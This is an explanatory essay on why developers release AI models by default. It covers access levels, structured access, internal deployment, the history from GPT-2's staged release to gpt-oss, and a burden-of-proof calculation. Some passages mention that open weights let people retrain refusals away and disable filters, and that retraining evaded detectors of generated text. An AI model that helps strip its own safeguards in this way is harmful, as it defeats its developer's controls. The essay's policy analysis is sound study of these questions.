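# Why AI models are released by default, and what would change that

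## What counts as releasing a model

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the organisation that built it use it. They may use it through a chat product, send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), or download it as a file. Developers are the companies and research groups that train models and decide who may use them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For most of the field's history, developers have released the models they built and tested, and have needed a reason only to hold one back. But "release" can mean selling access to a few dozen vetted companies or publishing a file that anyone can copy, and these leave the developer with very different options if something goes wrong.

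### The model and its weights

Training starts with a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer repeatedly runs data through the program, compares the output with the output it wants, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the data is mostly text and the task is to predict the next fragment. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, sort the parts of a model into datasets, code and weights. Someone who only wants to use the model needs the weights and the code that runs them, but not the training data.

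Besides a model, a chatbot product includes an interface, standing instructions from the developer, logs, and usually a filter that screens requests or answers. Basdevant and colleagues treat safeguards as an attribute of this larger system, which is mostly right, although developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A person who obtains only the weights may therefore get the model's abilities without much of the protection.

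A model can reach its users as a service or as a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. A developer can share the tool and keep the information. In a hosted service, the user sends a request to servers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and the user receives only the answer. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

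Shevlane argues that a developer sharing knowledge of how to do something can't publish the harmless part and keep back the harmful part, because the same knowledge serves good and bad uses. The recipient has either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers encountered this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the code that produces text. The model was unusable without that code, but users could find a substitute online and gain full use of the model.

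Shevlane's alternative, structured access, is a controlled interaction in which the user never holds enough information to rebuild the model. It needs two sets of controls:

- Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some sit in the software, as when a developer trains a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill. Others are procedural, such as vetting customers and turning away anyone who wants the model for medical diagnosis.
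- Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from retraining the model or building a copy. Without them the use controls are worth little, since anybody who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model offered from 2020, is an early example of access through an API. OpenAI sorted uses into those that were generally safe (such as pulling keywords out of a passage), those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as social media posts), and it could watch for customers who broke these rules.

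### Four levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels, based on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The list is useful, but staged release is a timetable rather than a level of access. The developer widens access in steps, with time for study between them, as OpenAI did when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Gating, the choice between selected users and everybody, can apply at several levels, because a developer can gate either a website or a download. Four levels are mostly enough to show what a developer can still monitor, limit or withdraw: the developer alone, selected partners, a hosted service for the public, and open weights.

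As long as only a developer's own staff can use a model, the developer can log every request, change the model overnight or delete it. At the most closed end of this level, Solaiman notes, only a small group inside the organisation knows the model exists. But a developer may not use all the control it has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies that run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that can give internal systems permissions no customer gets, such as launching training runs.

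Selected partners usually reach a model through a service, so the developer keeps nearly all of these powers and also chooses whom to trust. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model with strong abilities in cybersecurity and biology, describes an arrangement in which only vetted organisations get access. By default, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, although some security customers who already had a no-retention arrangement may keep it for now. An earlier version, Mythos 5, was withdrawn for a time, and Anthropic later restored it to a set of US organisations with the US government's approval. Partners can still let others in by sharing a login or a screen, as Solaiman points out, and gating a download is unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles.

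A hosted service that is open to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms is a general release. The developer no longer chooses who uses the model, but it keeps most other forms of control. It can log activity, cap the number of requests, block accounts, tighten the rules, and remove an ability that proves harmful. It can even let customers adapt the model, by vetting their proposals and doing the retraining on its own servers. But it can't take back answers that users already have. Rivals can train their own models on those answers (a technique called distillation), and quotas on requests only partly prevent this. Outsiders can also work out facts about the model. According to Solaiman, researchers worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API, using a testing tool from EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective.

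With open weights the developer publishes the file, and its control more or less ends there. It cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines, and they can disable content filters or retrain the model. It also cannot get the file back. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, every existing copy still has it. So the choice is reversible in one direction only. A developer with a hosted service can publish the weights next year, but a developer that has published the weights can never again make its own service the only way in. This can happen by accident, too. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights at a later stage; Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. (Solaiman keeps the label "fully open" for releases that include the training data and everything else, but the weights alone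 are enough to make the step irreversible.)

Researchers have tried to build controls into the model file, for example by making the weights perform well only with a secret key, or by making the network so sensitive that retraining ruins it. Shevlane reviewed these methods and judged structured access on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle".

Cost is a more substantial barrier. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from access to it, meaning the money, skill and equipment people need to use it. The paper estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors, which together cost about $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. Few people can run that at home, but they can rent the hardware, and small distilled versions of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer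 DeepSeek, run on a personal computer. The cost would probably stop a university researcher before it stopped a well-funded attacker, and the developer can't control who is able to pay it.

### Release, disclosure and internal use

Disclosure means publishing information about a model, such as its existence, abilities, risks or outputs. A developer can disclose a lot about a model without releasing it. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind announced its language model Gopher, but both models stayed closed. In 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not make generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as Anthropic's first model card for a model without a commercial release. A developer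 can also release a model without disclosing everything about it. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through its API, but Solaiman and colleagues found no public information on what the model cost to host.

Publishing a model's outputs is a borderline case of release. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of the structure of coronavirus proteins, but no way to request more. Shevlane counts this as a form of deployment in which the model never leaves the developer's hardware. On this view, though, every published result from a model would be a release. A better test seems to be whether outsiders can send the model their own requests, which the biologists could not do.

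Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model for real work, such as writing code, generating training data or helping to design the next model. It often comes before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and that a developer might also never release a model it uses internally.

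Researchers disagree about whether "internal deployment" should also cover models that outsiders can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper also require exclusive use. The argument for this restriction is that systems with outside users are more visible. Kwon and Casper observe that such systems generate user reports, independent research and press coverage, while purely internal ones generate none of these.

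*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the restriction. It counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operating infrastructure. These include doing AI research, evaluating models and generating training data. The paper argues that, for most concerns, outsiders need to know how much autonomy a model has inside the company and what controls apply to it there, whether or not customers also have it.

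The exclusive definition implies, oddly, that GPT-4's internal deployment ended on launch day, although OpenAI's staff presumably went on using it much as before. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Stix and colleagues define internal deployment for systems, not models, and count settings such as prompts and databases as parts of a system. A developer's unrestricted in-house version could therefore remain "exclusive" after a restricted version of the same model went on sale. But the exclusive definition would still leave out a released model that does sensitive work in its ordinary form, and that seems enough to prefer the broader definition. The broader definition's list of privileged tasks may be a little too short. Pistillo's account of internal deployment also covers legal and personnel departments, and "real work inside the developer" is an easier test to apply.

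Charnock and colleagues think exclusivity matters, but they want a separate word for it, "unreleased". Their reason is that outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced unreleased models can do, and so how much harm would follow if an adversary stole them. Whether a model is unreleased doesn't determine whether its developer uses it, since a developer can leave an unreleased model idle and use a released one every day.

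A developer withholds a model when it has finished the model but decides not to make it generally available, either temporarily or permanently. A half-trained model is unreleased but not withheld, because it isn't finished. If a developer sells a finished model only to partners, it is withholding the model from the public, even though the model no longer counts as unreleased.

These distinctions have legal consequences. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. According to Kwon and Casper, California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models explicitly address internal use, but a proposed federal statute, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, ties enforcement to external release.

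### Three hard cases

Anthropic sells access to Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. This is a release because outsiders can use the model. It is not a general release, because accepting the ordinary terms is not enough to get access.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation, the same underlying model also has a version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has released the model generally but withheld some of its abilities, so whether the model counts as released depends on which abilities one means.

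In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The company later explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. This was disclosure without release, because mathematicians received the result but could not give the model their own problems.

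Against the three acts, and with GPT-4's months inside OpenAI for comparison, the cases come out like this:

| Case | Release | Disclosure | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations only | Yes, but not general | Yes, in a system card | Separate question; the sale is no evidence either way |
| One model in two forms, Fable and Mythos | General for Fable, vetted customers only for Mythos | Yes, in one system card for both | Separate question, as above |
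| Unreleased OpenAI model behind the Erdős result | No, at the time of the result | Yes, of an output | Doubtful: the result came from testing |
| GPT-4 in the six months before launch | No general release | The system card came with the launch | Yes |

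## How release became the usual outcome, 2015 to 2025

Before companies sold access to language models, researchers mostly gave their models away when they published papers. Between 2015 and 2025, who released models, how they did it and why all changed, but release remained the usual outcome. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, covers the first part of this change, using 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021.

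### Papers, code and models

In a typical machine-learning project, researchers take a familiar kind of model and change something, such as the training process. They test the new model on standard tasks, compare it with similar models, and write up the result in a paper of about eight pages for a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. The project also produces the trained model and the code that ran the experiment, which Shevlane compares to a biologist's lab notebook. Other scientists need the model and the code to check the result and build on it, so researchers upload them to public sites such as GitHub. If training takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, most colleagues can't repeat it, so the weights are the only practical thing to share.

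Career incentives also favour release. Publications get researchers jobs and promotions, and conference reviewers look favourably on papers that link to code. Once a paper is out, anyone may use its ideas, and the authors can demand only a citation. Reviewers judged scientific merit, and risks to society had no specific role in the review process.

AI researchers build the things they study, so anyone who downloads one gets a working tool, whereas a photograph of a new beetle species only shares information about the beetle. Shevlane writes that AI systems left the lab with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people initially treated them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines.

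Companies followed these norms surprisingly closely. Google had 178 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group, and Microsoft had 95. Shevlane has no firm explanation for why technology companies paid for so much open research. They may have wanted prestige or in-house experts for product work, or they may have been waiting for AI to become valuable enough to justify a less academic approach. Later events fit the last explanation fairly well.

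When OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

Even so, researchers never shared everything. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or labs always published systems that others could run. Many left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Researchers at Google and Facebook, for example, used in-house datasets that they did not share. Google also said in 2019 that it reviewed research for potential abuse before releasing it. The old default was therefore to publish the paper and usually some of the materials. A lab that held back a model in 2019 had precedent for withholding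 material, but it was unusual to give misuse as the public reason.

That reason had been gaining support for about a year. In 2018 a group of mostly academics and OpenAI staff published a report on malicious uses of AI. They noted that other people could reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. They also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, but left the question open. Soon afterwards OpenAI forecast in its new Charter, a statement of its principles, that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI lab was making this argument publicly at the time.

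### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI acted on the forecast in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, compared with 117 million for the first GPT. In OpenAI's best-known example, a user supplied the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued the story, naming a biologist from the University of La Paz. It often took several tries to get a passage this coherent, but earlier models had produced nothing nearly as good.

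A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane interviewed under a pseudonym, said staff became worried as they played with the model while it was still in training and began to think of it as deepfakes for text. Some people told him not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two after the elections, he was in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed by how good they had become.

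OpenAI had other motives too. The same employee said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, because the field had to start changing its publication norms while the stakes were low to be ready when they rose. OpenAI's staff also wanted to frame the discussion before Google, which they expected to release its work in the normal way. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a post about a related design that listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications.

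OpenAI publicly justified the decision mainly by the risk that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abusive posts on social media. On 14 February it published a paper and the smallest model, and withheld the training data, the training code and three larger models. It did not say whether it would release the rest, only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to call the policy "staged release".

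| Date (2019) | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, with a stronger detector |

(OpenAI's original paper gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.)

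Between the stages, OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger models: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Partners could use the models only for approved, non-commercial research. They had to report on their work every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, which suggests that this form of access would have been hard to extend to hundreds of groups.

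### What OpenAI and its partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported results on whether readers believed the generated text, whether anyone could detect it, and whether people were misusing it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested how credible readers found the models' writing. They gave the models the opening of a New York Times article, generated continuations, and selected the most readable ones. Readers considered the selected texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles.

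But a person had chosen the best samples, and a propagandist who wants thousands of articles can't check each one, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with a fully automated process. They found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the previous increase in size, and that the largest model was better mainly in its best outputs, not on average. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away and rated the story as credible because it sounded plausible. So when OpenAI released the third model in August, it probably gave up most of the protection against this risk that withholding its models had provided.

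A simple statistical classifier could tell GPT-2's text from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI then adapted another language model into a stronger detector, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. But the tests used equal numbers of real and synthetic texts. If only one article in a hundred were synthetic, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time in each direction would flag about five genuine articles for every synthetic one it caught.

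An attacker could also make detection harder by retraining the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and tried to detect the output with the original model, accuracy dropped to 76%. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly. After this retraining, an existing detector caught only a small share of the fakes, although it still almost never mislabelled human writing. Solaiman and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about automated detection, and recommended that platforms also look at information such as the timing of posts and the number of accounts sharing one internet address.

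OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found discussion of misuse and a small number of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of the original announcement had prompted much of the discussion.

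This was decent evidence about amateurs but, as OpenAI acknowledged, much weaker evidence about states and sophisticated criminal groups, which don't plan on public forums. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. For most of the nine months the public had only the two smallest models, so the lack of misuse couldn't show that releasing all four immediately would have been harmless.

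### Who else could build it

Staged release could work only until someone else published an equivalent model. Shevlane estimates that the computing power to reproduce GPT-2 cost between $25,000 and $50,000, which many research groups could afford. Several tried within months, and they made different choices about release.

In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news. Test readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team finished the project in about two months. They held back the largest version but published the training code and sent the full model to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by searching their names online. He told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," and believed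 that OpenAI had made a mistake in keeping its larger models from researchers who could study defences.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing power worth roughly $43,000, which Google had given him for free. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, talked to him about disinformation campaigns, and this moved him only partly. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. That researcher conceded that publishing the model would do little direct harm, but argued that a norm of letting developers take their time would matter a lot for later, more dangerous systems. Leahy was persuaded, and kept the model to himself. He described the existing norm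 as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". (His model also turned out to be considerably weaker than OpenAI's.)

In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, two and a half months before OpenAI released its own model of that size. The replica's scores on standard measures mostly fell between those of OpenAI's two largest models. Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed researchers who wrote the GPT-2 paper for technical advice and received no answer. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, which gave users more control over the style and content of the text. Salesforce discussed the release beforehand with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, but not with OpenAI's policy team.

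Google provided the free computing power partly because it wanted researchers to train large models on its own processors. People who built on that work would then find it easier to keep using Google's processors. Its rival NVIDIA had a similar interest, and in August published code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on its chips, but not the model's weights. Google's team asked the Brown students to release their replica quietly, to avoid bad publicity. Hardware companies had a commercial reason to help people release copies, even at this stage, when nearly everyone involved described release as a matter of science.

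OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success because it took four to seven months for a model comparable to the largest GPT-2 to become available to malicious actors, and because several groups followed OpenAI's example for a while. That seems a reasonable result for a capability that outsiders could reproduce for the price of a car, but it depended on people who had no obligation to cooperate.

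### The argument over publication norms

Many prominent researchers had criticised OpenAI from the start for withholding GPT-2. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that the decision was either futile or a media strategy to create hype. A professor at New York University expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the model within a month or two. Others saw nothing special to withhold, since GPT-2 used well-known methods on a larger scale. One researcher joked that a slight improvement on the previous best score for predicting Wikipedia text had made it dangerous.

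Shevlane thinks the structure of the field made the accusation of hype hard to avoid. Progress comes in many small steps, so it is difficult to say which paper should be withheld. A lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming to have built something new. University researchers already felt that companies took too much of the credit, so arguments about risk easily turned into arguments about credit.

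Whittlestone and Ovadya try to separate the beliefs behind the dispute. People disagreed about whether misuse was more dangerous than concentrating AI in a few wealthy labs, whether holding a model back would achieve anything if others could build it, and how soon much more harmful systems would arrive. The evidence on GPT-2 itself mostly favoured the critics, since nobody found serious misuse and replicas appeared within months. But a delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare defences, as they do in computer security. The argument that changed Leahy's mind was about later models, so evidence about GPT-2 could not settle it.

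Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Solaiman and colleagues also treated it as practice for harder cases. They recommended better frameworks for weighing risks against benefits, legal and technical infrastructure to let outside researchers help analyse risks, and more communication between labs. Before its announcement, OpenAI had not known how soon others would publish similar systems, and it was largely unable to find out how far the replication efforts had got.

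A survey run from 16 September to 13 October 2019, just before the final GPT-2 release, gives some idea of what ordinary researchers thought. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. They asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of serious, informed discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. A majority agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support it.

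Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, on a six-point scale. Of those who rated a high-level description of the methods, 84% thought researchers must share it every time. Only 22% of those who rated the trained model thought the same, the lowest share for any of the seven items. Most respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share code, data and models, but not required to. They found no significant difference between universities and companies on these questions.

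Someone can favour a discussion before publication and still expect it to end in publication nearly every time, so the 59% is not evidence of support for withholding models. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and a sample of conference authors probably underrepresents people who build products. The 22% figure means that few researchers, even among those who valued openness, thought science strictly required them to hand over the finished model, which is the part a malicious user would most want.

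NeurIPS made the most ambitious attempt to institutionalise such review. In 2020 the conference required a "broader impact" statement with each paper and added an ethics review. It accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year, flagged 13 submissions for ethical review and rejected four of those on ethical grounds. Many researchers objected to the statements, arguing that most papers had no ethical significance of their own, and Shevlane judged the statements generally poor. The organisers weakened the requirement in 2021. By then conferences were losing influence over the most important models, because the companies that built these models had begun to sell access to them.

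### From papers to products

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a non-profit and a business. GPT-3, which it presented in May 2020, became its first product. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, under rules that included a ban on targeted political messaging. By March 2021, the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

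The larger scale also made copying harder. Shevlane cites an estimate of about $5 million for the computing power to train GPT-3, roughly a hundred times the upper estimate for GPT-2, so an undergraduate with free processor time could no longer copy the model. This removed much of the conflict of 2019, and with an API, OpenAI no longer had to choose between publishing the file and keeping the model to itself. It was still cautious and kept a waiting list until November 2021. But its reasons for giving people access had changed. Scientists share models so that others can check and extend the work, and API customers could do little of either. OpenAI gave them access because they paid for a model they found useful.

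Release was not yet automatic for a finished chatbot, and other companies took longer to release theirs. Google announced the conversational model Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered neither to the general public. It cited safety and bias when it decided against a public demonstration of Meena, and in August 2022 it let small groups try LaMDA in a restricted app.

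Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also waited. According to its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It says it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

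That gap had narrowed because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI called it a research preview and made it free, and more than a million people signed up within five days. Less than ten weeks after the launch, on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day, and Anthropic made Claude available in March. Google now had more to lose by waiting, because a competitor's product was attracting the public. The risks that had made it hesitate remained, and the models were not much more reliable than they had been ten weeks earlier.

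In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted the weights on an online forum, making them available to anyone. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use them commercially. The leak had undermined Meta's plan to release LLaMA selectively, much as replication had undermined the plan to release GPT-2 slowly, and in both cases the developer soon published more.

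Meanwhile, labs were publishing less about how their models were built. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Under the norms of 2018, a lab might have published all of this and left others to decide whether the model was worth turning into a product. The public could pay to use GPT-4 on the day it was announced, but other researchers could not have rebuilt it from the report. OpenAI had correctly predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, but this did not lead to fewer releases.

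### Test, add safeguards, release

By this time most leading developers followed a similar routine. They built a model, tested it for dangerous behaviour, added safeguards, and launched it. Before a launch they hired "red teams", people who deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model. They also trained models on human ratings so that the models would refuse some requests, published system cards, and paid outsiders who reported flaws. From 2023 some added frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities to required safeguards. After Anthropic held back a model in 2026, The Decoder concluded that the industry had never taken up staged release and had instead chosen to secure models and then ship them.

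Developers stopped publishing a model in a series of sizes for the sake of caution, but they kept waiting lists, trials with selected testers, and limits on new features. The purpose of delaying a release changed more. In 2019 OpenAI used the months between stages to find out whether it should release the next model at all. It spent the six months before GPT-4's launch largely preparing for a release it already intended. Test results could still change the date, the filters or the terms of use. They could in principle have stopped a release, but a developer that had spent heavily on a product and promised it to customers was more likely to look for another safeguard.

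Postponements from this period fit the pattern. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. On 12 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release planned for the following week, saying the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that this was the second delay that summer. Altman said he didn't know how long the tests and review would take, and noted that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights after release.

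The delay was a real act of caution, but Altman presented only the timing of the release as undecided. Before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy of the model for harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. It published the weights on 5 August 2025 under the name gpt-oss.

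## What it means for release to be the default

In arguments about AI models, "default" can mean what usually happens, what happens if nobody makes a decision, or what happens unless someone proves a case against it. People often switch between these meanings, but most disputes about release are about who has the burden of proof.

### Frequency, inaction and burden of proof

Release is the default in the sense that developers have usually released the models they finished, but this doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually approves most of the new drug applications it receives, but the company always has to show that its drug works and is acceptably safe, and the agency refuses approval if it doesn't.

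If "default" literally means what happens when nobody acts, then the default is that a model isn't released. A finished model stays on the developer's servers until staff build a service around it, write the terms and set a price. Once a company has announced a launch date, however, the release goes ahead unless someone stops it. When OpenAI was about to publish its open-weight model in July 2025, Sam Altman had to step in to stop it.

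A burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits a defendant who may well be guilty if the prosecution has not proved guilt. A full description of a burden includes who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and who judges it.

The dispute over GPT-2 was mostly about what a lab should do by default when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous. Both sides knew that labs normally published their models, so more data on how often they did would not have settled it. Neither side had good evidence about misuse. OpenAI's critics thought that a lab needed to demonstrate a danger before withholding anything, while the researcher who persuaded Connor Leahy to keep his replica private thought that developers should have time to find out whether a model was dangerous before releasing it.

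The same assumption can appear in arguments for caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, "to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's chief executive is arguing for more restraint, but under this wording developers release a model unless something looks wrong. They could instead hold it back until there is good reason to think it safe. The two policies differ only for models whose test results are unclear, which are the models people argue about.

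### A threshold for release

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose that release brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss H if it goes badly, and that the probability of its going badly is p. Count withholding as zero. The expected value of release is then

(1 − p) × B − p × H,

which is positive when p is below B / (B + H).

If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The expected value of release is 0.79 if the probability of the loss is 1%, and −1.1 if it is 10%.

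Now suppose that the developer's tests show only that p is between 1% and 10%. If others have to show that release is too risky, they can't, because p may be 1%, and the developer releases the model. If the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, it can't, because p may be 10%, and it does not release the model. The outcomes differ even though the test results and the values that people put on the benefit and the loss are the same in both cases.

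Instead of relying on a default, the developer could average over its uncertainty and act on the result, but the average depends on how it spreads probability across the range. If every value of p between 1% and 10% is equally likely, the average is 5.5%, and the developer should withhold. If each doubling of p gets equal weight, so that p is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 5% and 10%, the average is about 3.9%, and the developer should release. The tests don't favour either assumption, so the developer's choice between them determines whether it releases the model, just as a default would have.

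Better testing narrows the range of estimates for p. If new tests put p between 1% and 3%, the model would be released under either burden of proof, and if they put it between 6% and 10%, it would be withheld under either. The amount of testing needed depends on the size of the possible loss. The table shows how many independent trials, all without a failure, would establish with 95% confidence that p is below the threshold.

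| Loss if release goes badly (benefit = 1) | Release is worthwhile below | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 4.8% | about 60 |
| 100 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

These numbers are optimistic, because a developer can't release the same model 60 times into 60 separate worlds. It can measure how often the model answers a dangerous request, but to estimate p it must also estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many could act on the answers, and how much damage they would do. Thousands of additional test questions would improve only the measurement of how often the model answers.

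Testing also does not change the danger, but safeguards can reduce it, which is why Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a fixed probability of disaster. A developer that finds the probability too high can add a filter, restrict access, and calculate it again.

The rule fails in at least three situations. If the possible loss has no upper bound, as some people believe is true of human extinction, the threshold falls to zero and no release is acceptable, however unlikely the loss. But if withholding also carries a tiny chance of an unbounded loss, for example because a more careless developer takes the lead, the rule gives no guidance.

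The rule also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. A hospital that criminals attack with a model's help may never have used the model. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss of 20, and counted only its own gains and losses, it would release at any risk below 33% instead of 4.8%. Even if it counted everyone's gains and losses accurately, the total would not show why the hospital should accept its share of the loss.

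Irreversible choices cause a different problem, because the rule compares releasing now with never releasing and leaves out waiting. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and a further test would reveal which. The average is 4%, so under the rule the developer should release, with an expected value of 0.16. But a developer that waits for the test and releases only if p is 1% can expect about 0.40. If it is publishing open weights, which it can't recall, it should wait unless delaying would lose more than the difference of roughly 0.24. With a hosted service, it could release the model now and restrict it if the test shows that p is 7%, so waiting is worth less, although some of the harm might occur before it reacts.

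### The if-then rules of the developers

Under developers' frontier safety frameworks, a developer must satisfy itself that its safeguards are adequate only after someone there finds that a model has a listed ability. If nobody does, the framework provides no reason to hold the model back.

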